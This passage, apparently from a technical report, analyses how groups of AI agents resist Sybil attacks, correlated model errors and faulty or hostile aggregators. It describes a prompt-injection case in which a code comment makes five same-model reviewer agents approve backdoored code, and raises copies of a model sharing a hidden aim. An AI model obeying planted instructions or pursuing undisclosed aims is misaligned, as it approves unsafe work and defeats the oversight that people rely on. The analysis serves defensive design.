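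Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network has no practical way to prevent it without a central authority that vouches for identities.

### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

Douceur's model helps the defenders by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a limited time and that participants can use cryptography. But a participant knows a stranger only by an identity, such as a public key, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. A signature can show that two messages came from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different parties.

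Without an authority, two strangers can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle at the same moment. Douceur proves that such tests have several weaknesses:

- A party with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ten members.
- If members take the test at different times, one party can pass it any number of times with the same computer.
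- If the group admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for, q dishonest members can bring in unlimited false ones.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a party with minimal resources can collect vouchers under several names. With 100 honest members and q = 10, it can obtain ten identities.

If each dishonest party can pose as ten, a group that can tolerate one-third of its identities being false can tolerate only one dishonest party for every thirty identities.

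The argument matters most for open networks that any agent can join, and less for seven companies that know one another, because they can agree by contract who runs which agent.

### Defences and their costs

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but it needs a central authority that gives each party exactly one identity. This brings back a trusted centre, but the centre never has to see anyone's judgments. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a legal entity that has passed an identity check, with a cryptographic proof of the check. An attacker could still set up several companies, but that costs more than generating keys.

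A group can also charge for membership or require a deposit. Against 20 honest agents, an attacker needs ten identities to break the one-third limit, so a fee of $1,000 per identity makes the attack cost $10,000. That is little protection for a decision worth $1 million, and the fee may already be too high for a small honest member.

Existing systems can be far cheaper to attack. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording AI agents' identities and reputations on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to May 2026 and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, for coordinated Sybil activity. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was between $0.0027 and $0.055. Without the flagged reviews, between 16% and 87% of the rated agents had no valid reviews left. The evidence of coordination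 is circumstantial. It relies on which accounts first received money from the same source, and a platform that funds accounts for many separate customers might look similar.

Proof of work replaces the fee with computation. In Douceur's version, a newcomer receives a random value and must find numbers that combine with it to give a hash (a scrambled output) ending in a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average work, while checking an answer takes one step. But attackers can rent many computers for the few minutes the test lasts. Members could instead prove continuously that they are storing large amounts of data, but this would use up most of an honest member's storage.

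Some systems, such as the protocol for shared knowledge bases in *Deliberative Curation* (2026), give new identities minimal influence and make them earn more through work that passes review. The paper acknowledges that this delay is a weak barrier against a patient attacker, and recommends registration costs and limits on how fast anyone can create identities.

The last approach uses trust links between members. False identities can trust one another freely, but they can affect the rest of the network only through links from honest agents. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this to payments between AI agents. Every link has a capacity, the amount of money one agent is willing to risk on another, and a payment needs a path with enough free capacity. If honest agents have only two links to an attacker's identities, each with a capacity of $10, the honest agents can never have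 more than $20 at risk. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities, and approving a typical payment cost $0.04 to $0.21.

The system still needs some trusted members at the start, and the limit depends on how well honest agents choose whom to trust. An attacker can also pay honest agents and then give them bad reviews, which uses up capacity that others need. AgentValve restricts this damage to a fixed multiple of what the attacker pays.

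An earlier system, SumUp, used the same idea to limit votes. For judgments, however, this defence conflicts with gossip, which relies on links between groups. The defence works best when few links lead to the attacker's identities, but an honest group with few links to everyone else looks the same. Limiting that group's influence would suppress honest judgments, and adding links to the group could let an attacker in.

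### When copying costs almost nothing

Some online services prevent people from voting twice by checking that each account belongs to a different human being. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for AI agents, which have no body to check and are very easy to duplicate. It suggests identifying agents by their model, operator or a deposit instead, but describes the problem as unsolved.

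Tests of competence don't help, because every copy of a capable agent passes. Looking for accounts that write alike doesn't help much either, because one language model can write in many styles.

It is also unclear what a group should count as one voter. A company that openly runs 500 agents isn't attacking anyone, but giving it 500 votes lets it dominate the result. On Ethereum, one of the blockchains Xiong and colleagues studied, 1% of account holders owned 58.5% of the registered agents. Giving each owner one vote would be more sensible, but even separate, honest owners may all run agents on the same model.

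### The chance of exceeding F

Suppose each of seven agents has a 10% chance of being compromised. This figure is only an illustration. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more are compromised is

1 − 0.9⁷ − 7(0.1)(0.9⁶) − 21(0.1²)(0.9⁵) = 2.6%

If all seven run one model, and the risk is a flaw in that model, the chance is 10%, and all seven fail together.

Using a few different models doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each model independently has a 10% chance of a flaw that compromises every agent running it:

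| Models in use | Chance that three or more agents are compromised |
|---|---|
| Seven models, one agent each | 2.6% |
| Four models, running 2, 2, 2 and 1 agents | 5.2% |
| Three models, running 3, 2 and 2 agents | 10.9% |
| One model | 10% |

Three models are slightly worse than one by this measure, because the model with three agents can exceed the limit by itself. To tolerate F failures, a group should therefore run no more than F agents on any one model.

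Different models can also share a flaw. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) represents this as a "common shock" that makes all models fail together, in addition to their separate failures. If 5% of each agent's 10% chance of failure comes from a common shock and the rest from separate failures, the chance of exceeding the limit is 5.4%. Adding agents doesn't solve this. With 22 agents and F = 7, the limit would be exceeded only 0.09% of the time if failures were independent, but the common shock would still exceed it 5% of the time.

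### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, but not how often agents are compromised together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

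The formula used earlier for three voters extends to any number. If the average correlation between agents' errors is ρ, then n agents provide as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many agents join, this can never exceed 1/ρ. Three studies from 2026 report these figures:

| Agents | Average correlation | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one small model, estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |
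| 30 answers from different small models, same task | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 9 models from 7 families, judging how sentences relate | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judging answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The first two rows come from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models. The third comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), and the last from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). Each of the three models in the last row was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

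Part of the correlation arises because some questions are hard, and independent experts would also tend to miss them. Kohli used disagreement among 100 human annotators to measure difficulty, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. But Kohli also treated the annotators' majority answer as the correct one, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

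The results also depend on the task, so two models that fail independently on one task may fail together on another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.74, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between a Claude and a Gemini model on 62 questions was 0.12, although the correlations among eight other models averaged 0.90.

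Correlations between pairs also don't show how often a whole group fails. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as independent agents would be. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these cases, since they would make every model appear wrong.

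The format of the questions mattered too. When 79 science questions were multiple choice, at least one model chose the right option on every question. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same ten questions. The work of agents that review code or write reports is more like the second test.

### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Suppose a piece of code is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a reviewer is right 90% of the time in either case. If the reviewer approves the code, the odds that it is safe are 9 to 1. If seven independent reviewers approve it, the odds are 9⁷ to 1, or about 4.8 million to 1. If the seven are copies that always make the same mistakes, the odds are still 9 to 1.

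Real panels fall between these extremes. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors had been independent.

Discussion among copies of one model can hide an error they all share. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of the copies' estimates by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

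### Does mixing models help?

Mixing models makes their errors less alike, but the group may still be less accurate than its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made of copies of each model. Yet none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

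Mixtures do better when their members are about equally good. Chen found that a mixture of three similarly accurate models was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average than three answers from the best single model. In Hossain and colleagues' study, six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. The majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models and 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone.

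Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used data compression to measure how much structure the writing of 38 models had in common. On ten unrelated sets of questions, the least similar pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. This measure could help a designer choose models, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether groups chosen this way perform better.

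These accuracy comparisons leave out the main security reason for mixing models. They identify the best model after marking its answers, whereas a group under attack doesn't know which model has the flaw. Accepting slightly lower accuracy may be worthwhile if it prevents one flaw from compromising every member. But weak models make more mistakes, and if the group counts unreliable members towards F, it can tolerate fewer actual attackers.

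### When the apparent majority is compromised

Suppose five of the seven reviewers run the same model, and a comment in the code contains an instruction that makes this model approve the code. These five each report a 0.95 probability that the code is safe. The other two run different models, find a backdoor and report 0.05 and 0.10. With F = 2, the W-MSR filter makes each of the five discard those two low reports. The other two reviewers each discard two of the five high reports but still average in the remaining three, so they move to 0.60 and 0.74 after one round, and eventually to 0.95.

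The filter still works as designed, but because the compromised agents are now the majority, it filters out the honest minority's judgments. The attacker needed only one comment, because all five agents read it and reacted in the same way. The attack didn't require false identities or control of five companies' computers.

A model's training could also leave it with an aim that its owners don't know about. Every copy would have that aim, and the copies could act together without exchanging messages, because each would respond to the same situation in the same way. It is unclear how often models from different developers would share such an aim, since the studies above measured only ordinary mistakes.

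Reputation weights would give no warning, because all the copies could have excellent records until the flaw or hidden aim took effect.

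## Peer exchange compared with a central aggregator

If one flaw compromises five of the seven reviewers, both a central median and gossip fail. The choice between the two designs matters when most agents are sound, because a central aggregator can then tolerate more liars than simple peer exchange. This holds only if the aggregator itself is sound.

### The seven reviewers under both designs

In the code review, with two liars who always report 0 and a threshold of 0.5, the designs compare as follows:

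| Design | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Central mean | 0.47 | Reject |
| Central median | 0.62 | Run |
| Repeated plain averaging among peers | Tends to 0 | Reject |
| Repeated averaging with the W-MSR filter | 0.623 | Run |
| Any central rule, if an attacker controls the centre | Anything | The attacker's choice |

Against two liars, the aggregation rule matters more than whether there is a central aggregator. Plain averaging fails with or without one, while the median and the filter both work. The filtered peer group is no more accurate than a well-designed central aggregator, but it protects against the situation in the last row.

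Agents that see only the announced result may not notice that an attacker controls the centre. Signatures help if the centre has to publish all the signed reports, because it can't alter them and anyone can recompute the median. But it can still leave out the three highest honest reports, in which case the median of the other four is 0.30 and the group rejects the code. The three reviewers would know that their reports were missing, but an outsider couldn't tell whether the centre had dropped them or the reviewers had never sent them.

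### How secure the centre has to be

A simple calculation shows how secure a centre must be to be worth using. In the earlier illustration, each of the seven reviewers independently has a 10% chance of being compromised. Suppose that compromised reviewers collude and lie as effectively as possible, and that the centre is an eighth party. Filtered gossip without signatures tolerates two liars among the seven reviewers, and a central median tolerates three.

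Gossip therefore fails if three or more reviewers are compromised, which has a probability of 2.57%. The median fails if four or more are, which has a probability of 0.27%, or if the centre is. If c is the centre's own chance of being compromised, the centre is the safer choice when

c + (1 − c) × 0.27% < 2.57%

which means that c must be below about 2.3%. This is almost the same as the chance that exactly three reviewers are compromised, because that is the only case in which the median survives and gossip doesn't.

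The centre must therefore be more than four times as secure as a typical reviewer. If the group appoints one of its seven members as the centre, the chance of failure is 10.1%, about four times the chance with gossip.

The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the reviewers are:

| Each reviewer's chance of compromise | Gossip fails | Median fails, with a perfectly secure centre | The centre is safer if its own chance is below |
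|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0034% | 0.00003% | 0.0034% |
| 5% | 0.38% | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 11.9% |

A trusted centre is most useful when reviewers are unreliable, because very reliable reviewers leave little for it to improve. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of being compromised, a centre must be about 300 times as secure as a reviewer to improve on peer exchange. At 20%, it can do so while being less than twice as secure.

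The comparison also depends on the peers' method. If they sign and forward their reports in a complete network, they also tolerate three liars, so the centre is the worse choice if it carries any risk. If they use the practical clipping rule, they are guaranteed to tolerate only one liar among seven. There is a 15% chance of more liars than that, so even a centre chosen from among the reviewers would have a better guarantee.

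All these figures are for worst-case attacks. Most experiments on language-model systems involve ordinary mistakes or a single planted error, so they can't confirm the thresholds, but they do show how the shape of a network affects the spread of errors.

### Hubs and meshes

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how readily agents repeat what they receive from one another. They gave a random codeword to one of five agents and counted another agent as reached once its output contained the codeword. They ran each network 20 times, for five rounds each time, and fitted a contagion model to the results. In this model, β is the chance that an agent repeating the codeword gets a given neighbour to repeat it in the next round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it.

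| Network | β | δ | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Star (one hub linked to four others) | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Mesh (everyone linked to everyone) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The codeword crossed each link nearly twice as readily in the star as in the mesh, but in the model the mesh's additional links roughly offset this difference. An error initially grows if βρ exceeds δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing who is linked to whom. For five agents, ρ is 2 in a star and 4 in a mesh, so βρ is 1.34 in the star and 1.48 in the mesh, and the codeword would spread about equally fast at first. It reached nearly everyone in both networks. Agents had no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so this experiment measures repetition more than belief.

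Where the error started made a much bigger difference. Xie and colleagues also planted an outdated notice about a data source in two star-shaped systems, built with the frameworks CrewAI and LangGraph. When the error started at the hub, it reached every agent. When it started at an outer agent, it reached an average of 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A hub can thus block most errors from the outer agents but not its own.

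The shape of the network doesn't fully explain how often false claims reach the final product. Claims that were deliberately false ended up there in 42% of CrewAI runs but in nearly all LangGraph runs, although both are star networks. The figure was also close to 100% for two mesh networks.

The pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, which came before their confidence-weighted protocol, compared good and bad centres directly. The group again had one strong agent and six weak ones, and all seven exchanged answers over several rounds. Their average accuracy at the end was:

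| Task | Star, strong model at the centre | Complete network | Star, strong model in an outer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judgments | 94% | 74% | 34% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 81% | 74% |

On both tasks, the complete network did worse than a star with a good centre and better than a star with a bad one. A group that knows which member is best should therefore put it at the centre. If the group doesn't know and picks the centre at random, it would get the bad star six times out of seven. Its expected accuracy would be 43% on safety judgments and 76% on mathematics, both lower than the complete network's.

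As in the tests of that protocol, the weak agents didn't lie, and there were only ten hand-picked questions per task. The results therefore show the danger of an incompetent central aggregator, and a hostile one could presumably do more harm.

### Hierarchies, chains and flat teams

The results of two larger studies seem to conflict on which kind of team copes best with faults. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. They made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it introduced subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams, where agents talk to each other as equals, and 23.7% in chains.

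Huang and colleagues explain that the agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several versions of an answer and can notice when one is wrong. In a chain, each agent builds on a single version from the agent before it.

This is good evidence that a reliable central aggregator can limit the damage from a faulty worker. It doesn't show what happens when the aggregator is faulty, because the researchers never made the final decision-maker faulty. The comparison with flat teams is also uneven. The hierarchical systems had three or four agents, but one of the two flat systems had only two, so a single faulty agent was half the team. The other flat system used one model playing several roles. Neither flat system resembled a gossip network of seven agents.

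Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found almost the opposite ranking. In more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, they left the agents unchanged but dropped or corrupted some of their messages. With these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

Nearly all of this difference came from one stage, when an agent hands its evidence to the agent that verifies the work or makes the decision. When that message was lost, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When faults occurred at the two earlier stages tested, the difference was less than one point. The flat team did better because the evidence could still reach the decision-maker by a second route. Attempts to recover evidence failed when the same fault affected every route.

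The two studies are compatible. The hierarchy gave the top agent several versions of the answer to compare in the first study, but only one route to the evidence in the second. Having more than one independent source when the decision is made seems to protect a team, and either design can provide this.

Lost messages are easier to handle than lies in one way, because nobody chooses to lose the most damaging ones. But they can be just as hard to notice. When only part of a message arrived, 76.2% of the resulting failures had no immediate sign of a problem.

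### Joining results, counting votes and checking work

The most striking comparison of team designs comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and design, with the same tools and the same overall computing budget:

| Design | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
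| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized (all agents debate) | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid (an orchestrator and some peer exchange) | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralized (an orchestrator checks the work) | 4.4 | 46.3% |

By the first measure, centralized teams contained errors best and independent agents did very badly. Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 figure from records of the agents' work, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They report that the rate of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. Decentralized teams solved a slightly larger share of tasks than centralized ones.

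The "independent" design isn't a central vote either. Its aggregator joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them, so a mistake in any part went straight into the result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses this kind of system mathematically. Suppose n agents each do a different part of a job, each makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance of failure is

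1 − (1 − p)^n

which is at most n times p. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used no more than four agents, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure probabilities of this kind, although *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the figure alongside its theorem.

Now suppose a hub checks the parts and catches a share d of the errors. The chance of failure falls to

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

With seven agents and p = 0.1, the chance that at least one error remains is 52% if nobody checks and 16% if the hub catches three-quarters of the errors. If the seven agents instead all answer the same yes-or-no question and the hub counts votes, the majority is wrong only 0.27% of the time. Voting can correct errors only if several agents have done the same task, so someone has to check the work when agents have done different tasks.

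The best design also varied with the task. In financial research, which divides easily into parts, centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent and decentralized teams 74.5% higher. In web browsing, centralized teams gained 0.2% and decentralized teams 9.2%. In a planning task where every step depended on the one before, both designs did far worse than a single agent. None of these tests included adversaries.

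### Mutual critique and a named safety lead

A team with a centre can still have nobody responsible for checking the team's work as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave teams of Claude models two programming tasks in which safety conflicted with another goal. In one, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but doing both was impossible. In the other, they wrote a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and attract many views.

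The basic team had a manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work among the coders, who couldn't message one another. On the sepsis task, a single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than this team's. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes. The table shows how many points each added to the safety score, compared with the basic team:

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Share of recommended articles that were not misinformation |
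|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5* | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5* |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

*Too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Mutual critique didn't reliably help. The researchers had coders review one another's work, paired each coder with a reviewer, had the manager review everything, and told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. None of these approaches consistently made teams perform as well as a single agent.

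The safety lead was one of the coders, with responsibility for the safety of the finished program and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, adding this role alone closed the gap between teams and single agents. Agents in the basic team had seldom tested the whole program, and those that found a problem often left it for someone else. This behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender task, which may explain why the lead achieved so little on the recommender task without the written specification.

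These teams had no adversaries, so the results support a named checker only as a remedy for neglect. Permission to change any file would be useful to an attacker. A hijacked safety lead could do as much damage as a hijacked central aggregator, and the other agents might check even less because they knew someone else was responsible.

### Mixed designs

Designers often combine a central aggregator with peer exchange to try to get the benefits of both. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%, compared with 3.2% for decentralized teams and 1.8% for centralized ones. Some mixed designs do solve specific problems.

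**Rotating leaders.** If the seven reviewers take turns to decide alone, the two liars decide two questions out of seven. It's safer if the leader only proposes a result and at least five members must approve it. A dishonest leader then needs three honest votes, and the five honest members can approve a good proposal without the liars. The main damage is delay, because dishonest leaders can waste proposals before the first honest leader's turn. In a random order, they waste one-third of a proposal on average and two at most. But the honest members must be able to recognise a bad proposal, and an attacker who knows the schedule can try to hijack the next leader.

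**Random committees.** A large group can choose a few members at random and take the median of their reports. If 20% of a very large group are liars, they will be a majority on 3.3% of seven-member committees but only 0.1% of 21-member committees. In a group of seven reviewers with two liars, the liars would control one in seven random committees of three, but could never control a committee of five. Nobody should be able to influence the draw, and the committee should finish before an attacker has time to corrupt its members.

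Agents can post signed scores to a shared ledger that everyone can read, then each apply the same published rule, so no single party computes the answer. The rule might move any score more than 0.1 from the median to exactly 0.1 away, then take the mean. In the code review, this turns both scores of 0 into 0.52, and the result is 0.62. Because everyone reads the same record, no agent can give different scores to different peers. Agents that post late could adjust their scores in response to earlier ones, so everyone should first post a sealed commitment to their score and reveal it afterwards.

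Whoever operates the ledger can still delay or omit posts. A ledger also doesn't show how many separate parties are behind the scores. Xiong and colleagues found this weakness in ERC-8004, a standard already in use.

Xie and colleagues tested a layer of software that screens messages between agents without changing their network. It splits every message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts the confirmed ones, the software sends it back to the agent that made it. Uncertain claims either go through with a warning or get a fuller check, depending on the settings. One setting saves money by reserving the fuller check for agents in influential positions.

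With this layer, 89% to 94% of runs ended without the planted falsehood in the final product, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages before sending them. Blocking false claims was essential. In a separate test, a version that detected them but let them through kept only 3.1% of runs free of the falsehood, hardly better than the 2.2% with no defence. However, because the layer can block any message, it is a kind of centre, and an attacker who controlled it could suppress true claims.

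### Messages and model calls

For seven agents, a central median needs seven model calls and 14 messages, seven to send the reports and seven to return the result. Peer exchange in a complete network takes 42 messages per round. The number of model calls depends on whether software or the models themselves do the revising:

| Design | Messages | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Central median or vote | 14 | 7 |
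| Central model that reads the answers and decides | 14 | 8 |
| Six rounds of peer exchange, revised by software | 252 | 7 |
| Six rounds of peer exchange, revised by the models | 252 | 49 |
| Six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus | 252 | 91 |

Peer exchange takes little computation if each model makes one estimate and software does the rest, because the messages contain only numbers. It takes much more when the models read and rewrite answers in every round. The messages are also longer, since each agent reads six explanations instead of six numbers.

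The number of messages matters more in larger groups. A complete network of 100 agents sends 9,900 messages per round. The 5-robust network with 491 links described earlier would send 982 per round, while a central aggregator needs 200 in total. But a sparse network usually needs more rounds to reach agreement, which offsets some of the reduction in messages.

A central aggregator that does more than count judgments doesn't always use less computation than peer exchange. In Kim and colleagues' tests, orchestrators divided up the work and checked it over several rounds. Centralized teams averaged 27.7 reasoning turns per task, decentralized teams 26.1, hybrid teams 44.3, and single agents 7.2. For the same number of tokens (the units of text that models process), a single agent solved about three times as many tasks as either a centralized or a decentralized team.

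Screening also increases token use. For each usable result without the falsehood, Xie and colleagues' layer used about 21,000 tokens at the setting that used the fewest and about 58,000 at the strictest. The strictest setting kept 94% of runs clean, only five percentage points more than the 21,000-token setting.

Groups can avoid most of the model calls that discussion requires by voting first and exchanging arguments only when the votes differ. If seven reviewers disagree on one question in five and discuss it for six rounds, they average about 15 model calls per question, compared with 49 if they discuss every question. They would miss errors that all seven share, but discussion seldom corrects those anyway when the reviewers are copies of one model.
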